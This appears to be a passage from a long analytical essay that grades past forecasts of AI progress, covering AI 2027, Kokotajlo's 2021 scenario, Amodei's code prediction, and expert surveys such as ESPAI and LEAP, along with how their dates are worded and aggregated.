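
The misses on MATH, MMLU, the Olympiad, the ChatGPT tasks, FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Millennium problems share a small number of causes, so they are weaker evidence of pessimism than they would be if they were independent. Large language models improved faster than people expected in 2022 and 2023. From late 2024, companies trained models to reason at length before answering, which helped most with mathematics and code. Progress sped up again in 2026.

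If these are three independent surprises, an unbiased group would underestimate progress all three times with a probability of one in eight. That is some evidence of bias, but much weaker than the long list of failed forecasts makes it seem. The three may not be independent, since rising investment contributed to all of them. The AI Digest survey also shows that a group can avoid this error on most benchmarks, at least for one year and with some help from o3.

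The record therefore supports giving more probability to fast progress in coding and mathematics than most of these groups did. But we can't use it to calculate how many years to subtract from a forecast date for automated AI research. The median researcher's forecast for a Millennium problem was 27 years too late, while the 2016 forecasts for robots and games were often too early. Nobody knows whether forecasts of when AI will be able to choose good experiments will prove too late or too early.

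So far, the most accurate forecasters don't agree about the distant future. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 were slightly less accurate than people who expected it later, but the difference was not significant. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks, including those from AI.

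## How published scenarios and individual predictions about AI did

Surveys and tournaments put the same questions to everyone, but the people who made the best-known predictions about AI chose what to predict, put it in their own words and left others to work out later whether they had been right. Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo, the second written with colleagues, did well on technology and worse on politics. Company leaders have often predicted the right developments but expected them too early. These assessments depend a good deal on who grades the predictions.

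### Why predictions in prose are hard to grade

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows Hinton's advice was bad, but it doesn't show whether software outperformed radiologists, which is what he predicted.

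Predictions in prose also tend to lack probabilities. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research couldn't tell how likely the company thought this was. Some of Anthropic's wording, such as "we expect", implies a probability above 50%.

Graders also choose which claims to count. In April 2026 *AI 2027 Tracker* listed 53 predictions from *AI 2027* and rated 27 of them (51%) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Leaving out the nine that were not yet testable raises the share to 61%, and also leaving out the 13 rated only "emerging" raises it to 87%. AI Forecast Ledger instead collects the "loudest" predictions, and by September 2026 only one of the five it had settled was right. Loud predictions are often extreme, so this 20% is probably a poor guide to how ordinary forecasts do.

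A scenario is harder still to grade, because it is a single story. If it contains 20 independent claims, each 80% likely, the author should expect four to fail, and the chance that all 20 come true is about 1%. Errors therefore don't show that a scenario was bad unless the grader knows how many the author expected, and authors rarely say. Dates are hard to grade for the same reason. *AI 2027* followed its authors' most likely year, but their medians were later, so they thought events would probably unfold more slowly than in the story.

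### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year scenario for 2022 to 2026, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like so far* (2025) graded 35 of its predictions on the scale that Arb Research had used for science fiction writers. Kokotajlo was fully right on 7 of 9 predictions for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. In total, 19 predictions were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right and 7 were wrong.

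The grader spent about an hour on the marking, relied mostly on intuition and changed several marks after hearing from Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*, so another grader might have given different marks. One of the predictions that seemed most wrong was that the hype would fade in 2024 as chatbots stopped gaining users so quickly, but a reader replied that the prediction had been "completely on the money".

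Kokotajlo went through the essay himself with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table combines their discussion with dates from Astral Codex Ten.

| Prediction from 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Chatbots come first, then models that write "notes to self", then teams of AI agents | Right, and roughly on time |
| By 2023, training a model costs over $100 million and revenue covers it | Right |
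| By 2025, companies care more about letting models run longer than about making them bigger | Right |
| AI assistants take off in 2026 | Right |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly by 2026 | Too low |
| The US restricts chip exports to China in 2024 | Happened in 2022 |
| AI matches people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | Happened in 2022 |
| Companies create AI agents by training language models on games | Wrong; they used coding, mathematics and web research tasks |
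| New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | Wrong; the shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda surges | Much less than he expected |
| The internet splits into separate systems for rival ideologies | Wrong |

Kokotajlo's technical successes came from a simple method. He asked what the obvious next use of the existing technology was and what would follow from that, and he extended the trend towards larger models. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

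Kokotajlo also assumed a political trend would continue, but it reversed. In 2021 he thought technology companies were using their moderation rules to favour the left. He expected them to do this more effectively with AI, and their opponents to leave and build their own internet. Instead, many companies stopped, some moved towards Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter. Several of the essay's failed predictions about propaganda, censorship and the split internet depend on this one idea, so they are closer to one large mistake than to several. He is unsure how wrong he was about propaganda, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

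### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

*AI 2027* contains many more numbers than the earlier essay. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by giving each quantity a pace, where 1 means it is changing as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, in the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of the prediction. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

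The overall pace in February 2026 was about 65%, but that figure depends on the averaging method. The group averaged within each category and then across categories. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which the group thought deserved less weight. The result for the time horizon also depends on the baseline. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

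The scenario did worst on uplift, the measure closest to automated AI research, which is how much AI speeds up software research at AI companies. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift had advanced at just 17% of the scenario's pace, a figure hidden by the average. One of the scenario's authors replied that estimates of uplift are educated guesses, and that the figure was low mainly because the group had since lowered its estimate for April 2025, when the story begins. By the group's revised estimates, AI was speeding up this research about as much at the end of 2025 as the scenario had assumed it was in April.

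*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the overall pace was between 70% and 90% by August 2026. The rise from 65% is partly due to a change of method, because they dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench scores had fallen far behind the prediction.

They turn the pace into a date by stretching the calendar. They place the Automated Coder at the start of 2027 in the scenario, 1.75 years after the story begins. At 75% of the pace, that takes

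1.75 ÷ 0.75 = 2.33 years

which leads to about August 2027. A pace of 90% gives March 2027, and 70% gives October. This assumes that the pace stays the same, although the whole point of the scenario is that progress speeds up once AI does more of the research. Revenue and benchmark scores from 2025 contain little information about when that will start.

Outsiders have judged the scenario more favorably. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September. After six months, reality was therefore one month behind the scenario, moving at about 83% of the predicted pace. But these early predictions were fairly easy. The chapter on mid-2026 did worse. China has not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as the scenario predicted it would, and the AI Futures Project doubts that leading American companies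 are as secure as it predicted. It calls its prediction about public concern over AI its biggest error, because the polling measure it chose had not moved, though it now wonders whether that was a good measure.

### Five months ahead

In November 2026 the comparison reversed, and AI progress appeared to be ahead of the scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario reaches five months later. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive.

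If METR's estimate is right, things moved much faster than expected by forecasters whom many readers had found far too bold. But the estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, it contributed a factor of 1.2 to 2.4, and the low end would probably put reality behind the scenario again. The estimate also covers only one company. Even if reality is five months ahead of the scenario on this measure, it may be behind on others, such as benchmark scores or security.

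### "90% of the code"

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Fortune (2025) took this to mean 90% of all code, whoever produces it. Amodei added that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all code. The word "may" makes the second prediction almost impossible to prove wrong, so graders have concentrated on the first.

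Fortune judged that the prediction had failed badly. When the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI had written only 20–25% of the code that companies put into use.

Amodei may have meant only Anthropic's code. In October 2025 he appeared to say that AI was already writing 90% of it. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), a post from Redwood Research, used this more generous reading and concluded that the claim was still not true. By May 2026 the claim was nearly true, since Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its products and systems, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

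| Whose code | Date of check | Share written by AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | September 2025 | 20–25% of code in use | Far off |
| Anthropic's | October 2025 | Below 90% | Wrong |
| Anthropic's | May 2026 | More than 80% | Close, eight months after the deadline |

Redwood Research guessed that if AI wrote 90% of the code, as Amodei predicted, engineers would become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code that is hardly worth having. This is far below the tenfold increase in output that one might expect if people stayed as busy as before. Redwood also thought that a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would probably still be far from automating its engineers' jobs. Amodei's prediction was not a forecast of the Automated Coder, whatever share of the code AI ended up writing.

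### Were company leaders too optimistic?

Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were too optimistic, though "only a little". His rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction about code nearly fits this rule if he meant code at Anthropic, because Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code after 14 months.

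Todd also published his own numbers. The table sets them against the forecasts of others, mostly members of the LEAP panel.

| Question | Others | Todd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Mostly well below Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
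| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems | About 2054 (researchers' median) | 7% by December 2027 | September 2026 |

His forecasts for both benchmarks were closer than most panellists' but still far too low. He thinks only his revenue forecast may prove too high. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. In its scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

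The person who chose these questions and judged the answers was also a contestant. Eighteen months is a short period, and most of the large misses come from the same advance in mathematics and coding. The AI Digest survey used different questions, and its median forecasts for 2025 benchmarks were mostly close. Epoch AI saw little reason for forecasters as a whole to change their approach. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who answered the same survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been too optimistic on nearly every benchmark, but her forecast for AI revenue, about $17 billion, was just over half the actual figure.

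Todd's verdict on company leaders also depends on allowing for delays. AI Forecast Ledger makes no such allowance. It marks as missed Amodei's claim about code, Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. With an extra year, Altman's prediction arguably holds, since agents now write most of the code at a company like Anthropic, but Musk's is harder to defend.

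Todd's rule is also risky to use on longer forecasts. A six-month forecast is usually about finishing something a company has already begun, but OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 may depend on methods that nobody has yet found. OpenAI set that target about two and a half years ahead, and applying the rule's factor of one to three gives a range from March 2028 to early 2033.

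Cotra's predictions are easier to grade because they are about specific tasks. At the start of 2026 she published ten, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. One task she thought likely was playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old, and by August an AI had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She gave only about a 20% chance to writing a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science, but AI's recent proofs suggest it can now do this.

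She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. This is much more precise than most such forecasts, but no company is likely to run the test.

### Remembering the people who were right

People now cite Kokotajlo's 2021 essay because it came true. Many others wrote about the future of AI at the time, and hardly anyone grades the ones who were wrong. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, but one correct prediction is little evidence of how often Schmidt is right.

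An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose one scenario writer in ten has foresight. A writer with foresight has a 30% chance of producing a record as good as Kokotajlo's, and a writer without it has a 2% chance. Out of 1,000 writers, 30 of the 100 with foresight succeed, and so do 18 of the 900 without it. A reader who comes across one of these 48 successes should be about 63% sure that the writer has foresight. A reader who considers only the 2% chance of succeeding by luck might say 98%.

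A forecaster's later predictions are a fairer test, because readers pick the forecaster before seeing the results. *AI 2027* is that kind of test for Kokotajlo, and he did well again. But his two results aren't independent, because anyone who predicted in both 2021 and 2025 that language models would keep improving quickly would have looked good twice, even without other insight. When Collier asked how much his record should raise her confidence in *AI 2027*, he answered "not zero, but not infinite either".

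It is better to choose which forecasters to grade by their prominence than by their success. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu graded Zitron because he was the AI sceptic Luu saw people cite most. In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology firms no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Kokotajlo names people who erred in the other direction, including Amodei and a few others at OpenAI and Anthropic who had expected AGI by now. He thinks far more people dismissed AGI as science fiction. He may be right, but nobody has counted either group.

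### Does skill carry over to politics?

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that these reputations come from a period when the future of AI depended mostly on technology. People could forecast well then by taking a steady trend seriously even when its implications were strange. Nardo thinks the future of AI now depends more on politics, the economy and culture, where the same people have a worse record and there is no such trend to extend. Forecasters can't read off a graph whether the United States and China will negotiate, or whether job losses will cause a populist backlash.

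Kokotajlo's record mostly fits this pattern. His essay was wrong about propaganda and the split internet, and *AI 2027* was wrong about China, where DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. "Situational Awareness", a widely read 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that predicted AGI by 2027, is a similar case. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found three of its eight major predictions on track and only one clearly wrong, the prediction that freely downloadable models would fade away. That prediction mattered for the essay's argument about competition between countries.

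There are exceptions. Kokotajlo foresaw the American chip controls, which were a political decision, and *AI 2027 Tracker* found that relations between AI companies and the US Defense Department were developing earlier than in the scenario. Nardo also points out that *AI 2027*, with its two endings, is less precise than the 2021 essay, and attributes this to politics. Kokotajlo's explanation is that *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more technological change, including AI taking over AI research. The failures are too few and too closely related to show how much worse these forecasters are at politics, but they do show that success with technical trends is not a good reason to trust someone's political forecasts.

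Politics affects the date of automated AI research mainly because governments or companies might slow AI development. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would assume development goes as fast as is technically possible. It admitted that some of its forecasters had already been assuming this while its published notes implied the opposite. If a slowdown does come, nobody will be able to say for certain whether the dates it forecast before that decision were wrong.

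## The range of dates given by surveys, crowds and individuals

The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers gave 2116 as the date by which machines could do every human job. These dates are 89 years apart, but they refer to different events, and the forecasts were made three years apart. The table below lists the main dates that surveys, crowds and individuals have published since 2022.

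The 2023 ESPAI figures come mainly from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), with outer percentiles from Adamczewski. The dates from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). The Metaculus dates come from *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Brackets mark percentiles other than the 25th, 50th and 75th.

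| Respondents | When they answered | Milestone | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 1,714 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Early 2030s | 2047 | 2110 (80%) |
| ESPAI, 774 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2051 (20%) | 2116 | 2843 (80%) |
| ESPAI, 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a long-standing problem in mathematics | – | About 2054 | – |
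| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | October 2022 | "Advanced AI" that passes four tests | About 2047 | 2060 | 2120 (95%) |
| 2022 tournament, experts | October 2022 | The same | 2029 (5%) | 2046 | 2097 (95%) |
| AI Digest, 421 forecasters | Winter 2024–25 | Machines can do every task better than people | – | 2030 | 2040 (90%) |
| Metaculus, nearly 2,000 responses | February 2026 | AGI, including skill with robots | 2029 | 2033 | – |
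| LEAP, experts | Spring 2026 | AGI for non-physical work, if it comes before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| LEAP, superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | – | 2047 | – |
| Jack Clark | 2026 | An AI that can build its own successor | End of 2027 (30%) | End of 2028 (60%) | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | – | Mid-2028 | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | – | End of 2028 | – |
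| AI Futures Project's forecasters | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | – | 2027 | – |

Both LEAP rows assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist in each group thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% and reaches 50% only around 2057, so quoting 2050 alone makes their forecast seem about seven years earlier than it is. These figures are rough because they combine the medians of separate answers.

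In the AI Digest row, the percentages are the shares of respondents who expected the milestone by each date, according to Epoch AI.

The forecast most often quoted for AI researchers, 2047, is now three years old. AI Impacts ran its survey again in December 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and in early 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The table includes only one date from the newer survey, for a milestone that AI has already reached.

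### Dates for automated AI research itself

Most of the forecasts in the table are for AGI, which has to do many jobs unrelated to building AI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast the automation of AI research directly. He put the chance at 60% or more by the end of 2028 and, when he pressed himself for a figure for an earlier date, 30% by the end of 2027.

He bases his case on tests of the work that AI researchers do. In one test, an AI has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code, and the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In another, it has to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Anthropic's models made the program 2.9 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026, while a human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. AI did less well at improving small language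 models through further training, scoring 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions made by human experts.

Clark concludes that AI can already do much of the engineering, and perhaps all of it. He gave 2027 a lower chance because he thinks research also needs some creativity, which AI had not yet shown in a major way. Months later, Alpöge and Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, so his reason is now weaker, at least for mathematics.

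Clark's two numbers imply a 43% chance of automation during 2028 if it hasn't happened before then. After that the chance per year presumably falls, because he says that a failure to automate by the end of 2028 would reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods that people would have to fix. His forecast therefore assumes that today's methods are probably enough, and the remaining 40% of the probability could be spread over decades.

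The researchers in the 2023 ESPAI considered almost the same event and were far more doubtful. 80,000 Hours reports that their median chance of AI being able to do an AI researcher's job was 5% by 2033 and 10% by 2043. Clark's probability for 2028 was at least twelve times their figure for 2033. In the same survey, the 50% date for AI to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper was 19 years away, or about 2042. Researchers may think their own field is unusually hard to automate. When AI Impacts asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, more of them named one in computing and mathematics than in any other category.

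Forecasters can also predict how automation will affect the pace of AI progress. In METR's pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median estimate was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

The study measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with better methods. A new model that uses twice as much computing power, with methods that need half as much for the same result, has four times the effective compute. The question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. One year at the normal pace followed by one at five times that pace would be enough. But automation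 in late 2028 would come too late to count, so someone could agree with both Clark's 60% and the experts' 20%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 LEAP survey on AI research. Its closest thing to a date for automation is the median expert's forecast that, by the end of 2032, at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees will be worth $10 billion each. This is a poor substitute for a forecast about research, because a company's valuation can also rise in a bubble.

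### Different events under similar names

LEAP counts a commercially available system as AGI if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much as human labour. A footnote by the Forecasting Research Institute in the same post summarizes the milestone differently, as beating "the top human performance" on most such tasks.

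Metaculus' definition has four parts, one of which requires general robotic skill. 80,000 Hours thinks the definition is too hard to meet in some ways and too easy in others. Robots lag behind other AI, so an AI might be able to do any remote job and still fail. But the definition doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so an AI might pass without being able to automate research.

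The best estimate of how much definitions matter comes from Metaculus, which in October 2022 had one question about a weaker version of AGI and another about a stronger one. According to Hadshar, the median dates on the same day were 2028 and 2040, a gap of twelve years, although different people may have answered the two questions.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a more extreme example. They expected "advanced AI" by 2060, defined as an AI that could hold a convincing two-hour conversation with a suspicious judge, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview and learn an old Atari game quickly. After the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to transform the economy to the same degree, would exist by 2070.

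The definition can't fully explain that difference. During the tournament, superforecasters also estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists. They gave this 20.5% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100, which suggests roughly 42% by 2070. The later survey had more respondents, no rewards for accuracy and no discussion. Some of its answers are inconsistent. The median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100.

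LEAP's experts gave a later date than ESPAI's, even though they answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress and their milestone should be easier because it leaves out physical work. LEAP's date is 2050, or about 2057 without the assumption that AGI comes this century, and ESPAI's is 2047. However, LEAP requires a product on the market and agreement among panellists, while ESPAI requires only feasibility. The two projects also word their questions and combine the answers differently.

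### Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities

The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations in the 2023 ESPAI is the clearest sign of how much wording matters. AI Impacts assigned researchers to the two questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of people. It also asked half the researchers for the number of years until the milestone reached a stated probability, and the other half for the probability that it would arrive within a stated number of years. The table shows the median answers as entered.

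| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Researchers asked to name a year thought machines had a 50% chance of mastering every task within 20 years. Those asked to name a probability put the chance of this happening within 20 years at only 30%. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and found that the 50% date was 17 years away (about 2040) for the first group and 34 years away (about 2057) for the second. They don't know which version of the question gives more accurate answers, so they weighted both equally to get the published date of 2047.

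The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is harder to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Yet AI Impacts has found a gap of more than 60 years in all three surveys with published results, and in 2022 it was 104 years.

Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. Some people may have thought about when employers would actually replace workers, although the question told them not to. People also considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one before answering the question about all occupations, and thinking about real jobs may bring more obstacles to mind. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that some people imagined that priests,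 for example, would always be human, though they would have had to miss the survey's instruction to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage in itself.

This matters for the forecasts about AI researchers' jobs, because that question was in the occupations group. The 5% chance by 2033 also seems to come from the question format that produces later dates, since 2033 is exactly ten years after the survey. If AI Impacts had asked when AI could do every task in AI research, and let people name a year, the answer might have been decades earlier. Anyone quoting the 5% as the view of AI researchers should add that it comes from the wording most likely to give a low number.

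### Questions about what a panel will say

LEAP's organizers want to score long-range forecasts, but people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. The organizers therefore described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The first version of LEAP's white paper reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario.

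These are different quantities, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out. An example close to titotal's shows the difference. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, 90% of panellists will say so, and if it doesn't, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The average share of panellists who will choose it is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

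LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so 36% is the forecaster's best answer. If LEAP used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares.

The calculation also works in reverse. Suppose an expert answers 23% and expects 90% of the panel to recognize rapid progress if it comes. If the expert expects no panellists to choose "rapid" when progress is slower, their real probability of rapid progress is about 26%. If they expect 20% of panellists to make that mistake, it is about 4%. Nobody can tell from the answer which of these the expert believes.

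Many panellists probably didn't do this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't restate at the end what they were estimating. One superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted he had misread it. The 23% therefore mixes answers to different questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the paper to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of the Institute defended the format with the example of a panellist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. He argued that asking Bob what his colleagues will say gets useful information from him and lets the Institute reward him for accuracy. Karger also argued that the white paper's main findings have other support. titotal accepts this but replies that one answer can't separate a panellist's view of AI from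 their view of the panel. He suggests also asking for the probability directly, which would give an answer the Institute couldn't score but readers would understand.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, some homes have robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030. Someone who expects less progress than that still has to choose "slow", and may start to think of such robots as the minimum.

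LEAP's AGI question from spring 2026 avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities. It asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists, and for the year this will happen. But the answers depend on the panel as well as on AI. Forecasters who think experts will be slow to recognize AGI would give a later date than the one when they expect it to arrive, and nobody knows whether a panel will still exist in 2050.

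### Turning many answers into one date

AI Impacts calculated the 2023 survey's date of 2047 by combining researchers' forecasts. Each researcher gave three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

AI Impacts used the gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers, so its curve usually can't pass through all three points. One researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cuts the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. But Adamczewski tried curves that match every point exactly and found they made little difference to the combined result.

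The method of combining people's forecasts matters more. Suppose three forecasters give a milestone chances of 80%, 10% and 0% by 2035, and chances of 100%, 90% and 20% by 2100. The mean is 30% by 2035 and 70% by 2100, while the median is 10% by 2035 and 90% by 2100. The mean gives a wider range of dates because it includes the first forecaster's early dates and the third's late ones. Adamczewski found the same pattern for every milestone he examined.

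Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few people typed enormous numbers. The mean number of years until a 50% chance of automating all occupations was 784,000. The geometric mean of the odds gives extreme probabilities more influence than the ordinary mean does. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the second says 0.1% instead, the result falls to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. But a single forecaster at exactly 0% or 100% decides the result of the geometric method, and many of the fitted curves reach those values.

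| Analysis of the 2023 ESPAI | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski prefers the last row. Its central date, 2073, is 26 years later than 2047, and most of the difference seems to come from including the answers about occupations. Its range is narrower than the range for tasks alone, even though it combines two sets of answers that disagree by decades. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and advises quoting the 20% and 80% dates instead of a single year. (His repeat of the original method gives 2110 for occupations instead of the published 2116.)

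The mean is better for someone who doesn't know which expert to trust, since it gives the chance of being right after picking one at random. The median better describes a typical expert. LEAP reports medians, which may partly explain why its experts reach 25% only in 2039, while the ESPAI average reaches it in the early 2030s.

### Who answers

People who follow AI closely for its long-term effects give much earlier dates than AI researchers in general. AI Digest's forecasters gave a central date of 2030 for nearly the same milestone that ESPAI researchers, surveyed just over a year earlier, had put at 2047. AI Digest closed its survey in January 2025, after OpenAI had announced its o3 model, so news explains some of the 17-year gap. Most of the rest probably comes from who chose to take part. People may expect AGI soon because they know more about AI, or they may follow AI because they already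 expect AGI soon.

Skilled forecasters also disagree. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with excellent records and a strong interest in AI, gave a 63% chance of AGI by 2050. A few months earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI existed. The definitions differ and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but a threefold difference between two groups with good records shows that we can't choose between forecasts by track record alone.

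In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did, but in spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected AGI three years earlier than its experts did. They also gave an earlier median date for when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. Their median was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

In early 2025, leaders of AI companies gave some of the earliest dates, predicting AGI in two to five years. They see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also need to raise money, and people who doubt AGI seldom start a company to build it. The same applies to Clark, though he says his forecast rests on public information. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025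 and found a similar divide, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. But 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Low response rates are probably a smaller problem. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, but AI Impacts compared them with those who didn't. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to master all tasks 11 years earlier than others did, and they were only 84% as likely as average to respond, so a more representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

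### When they answered

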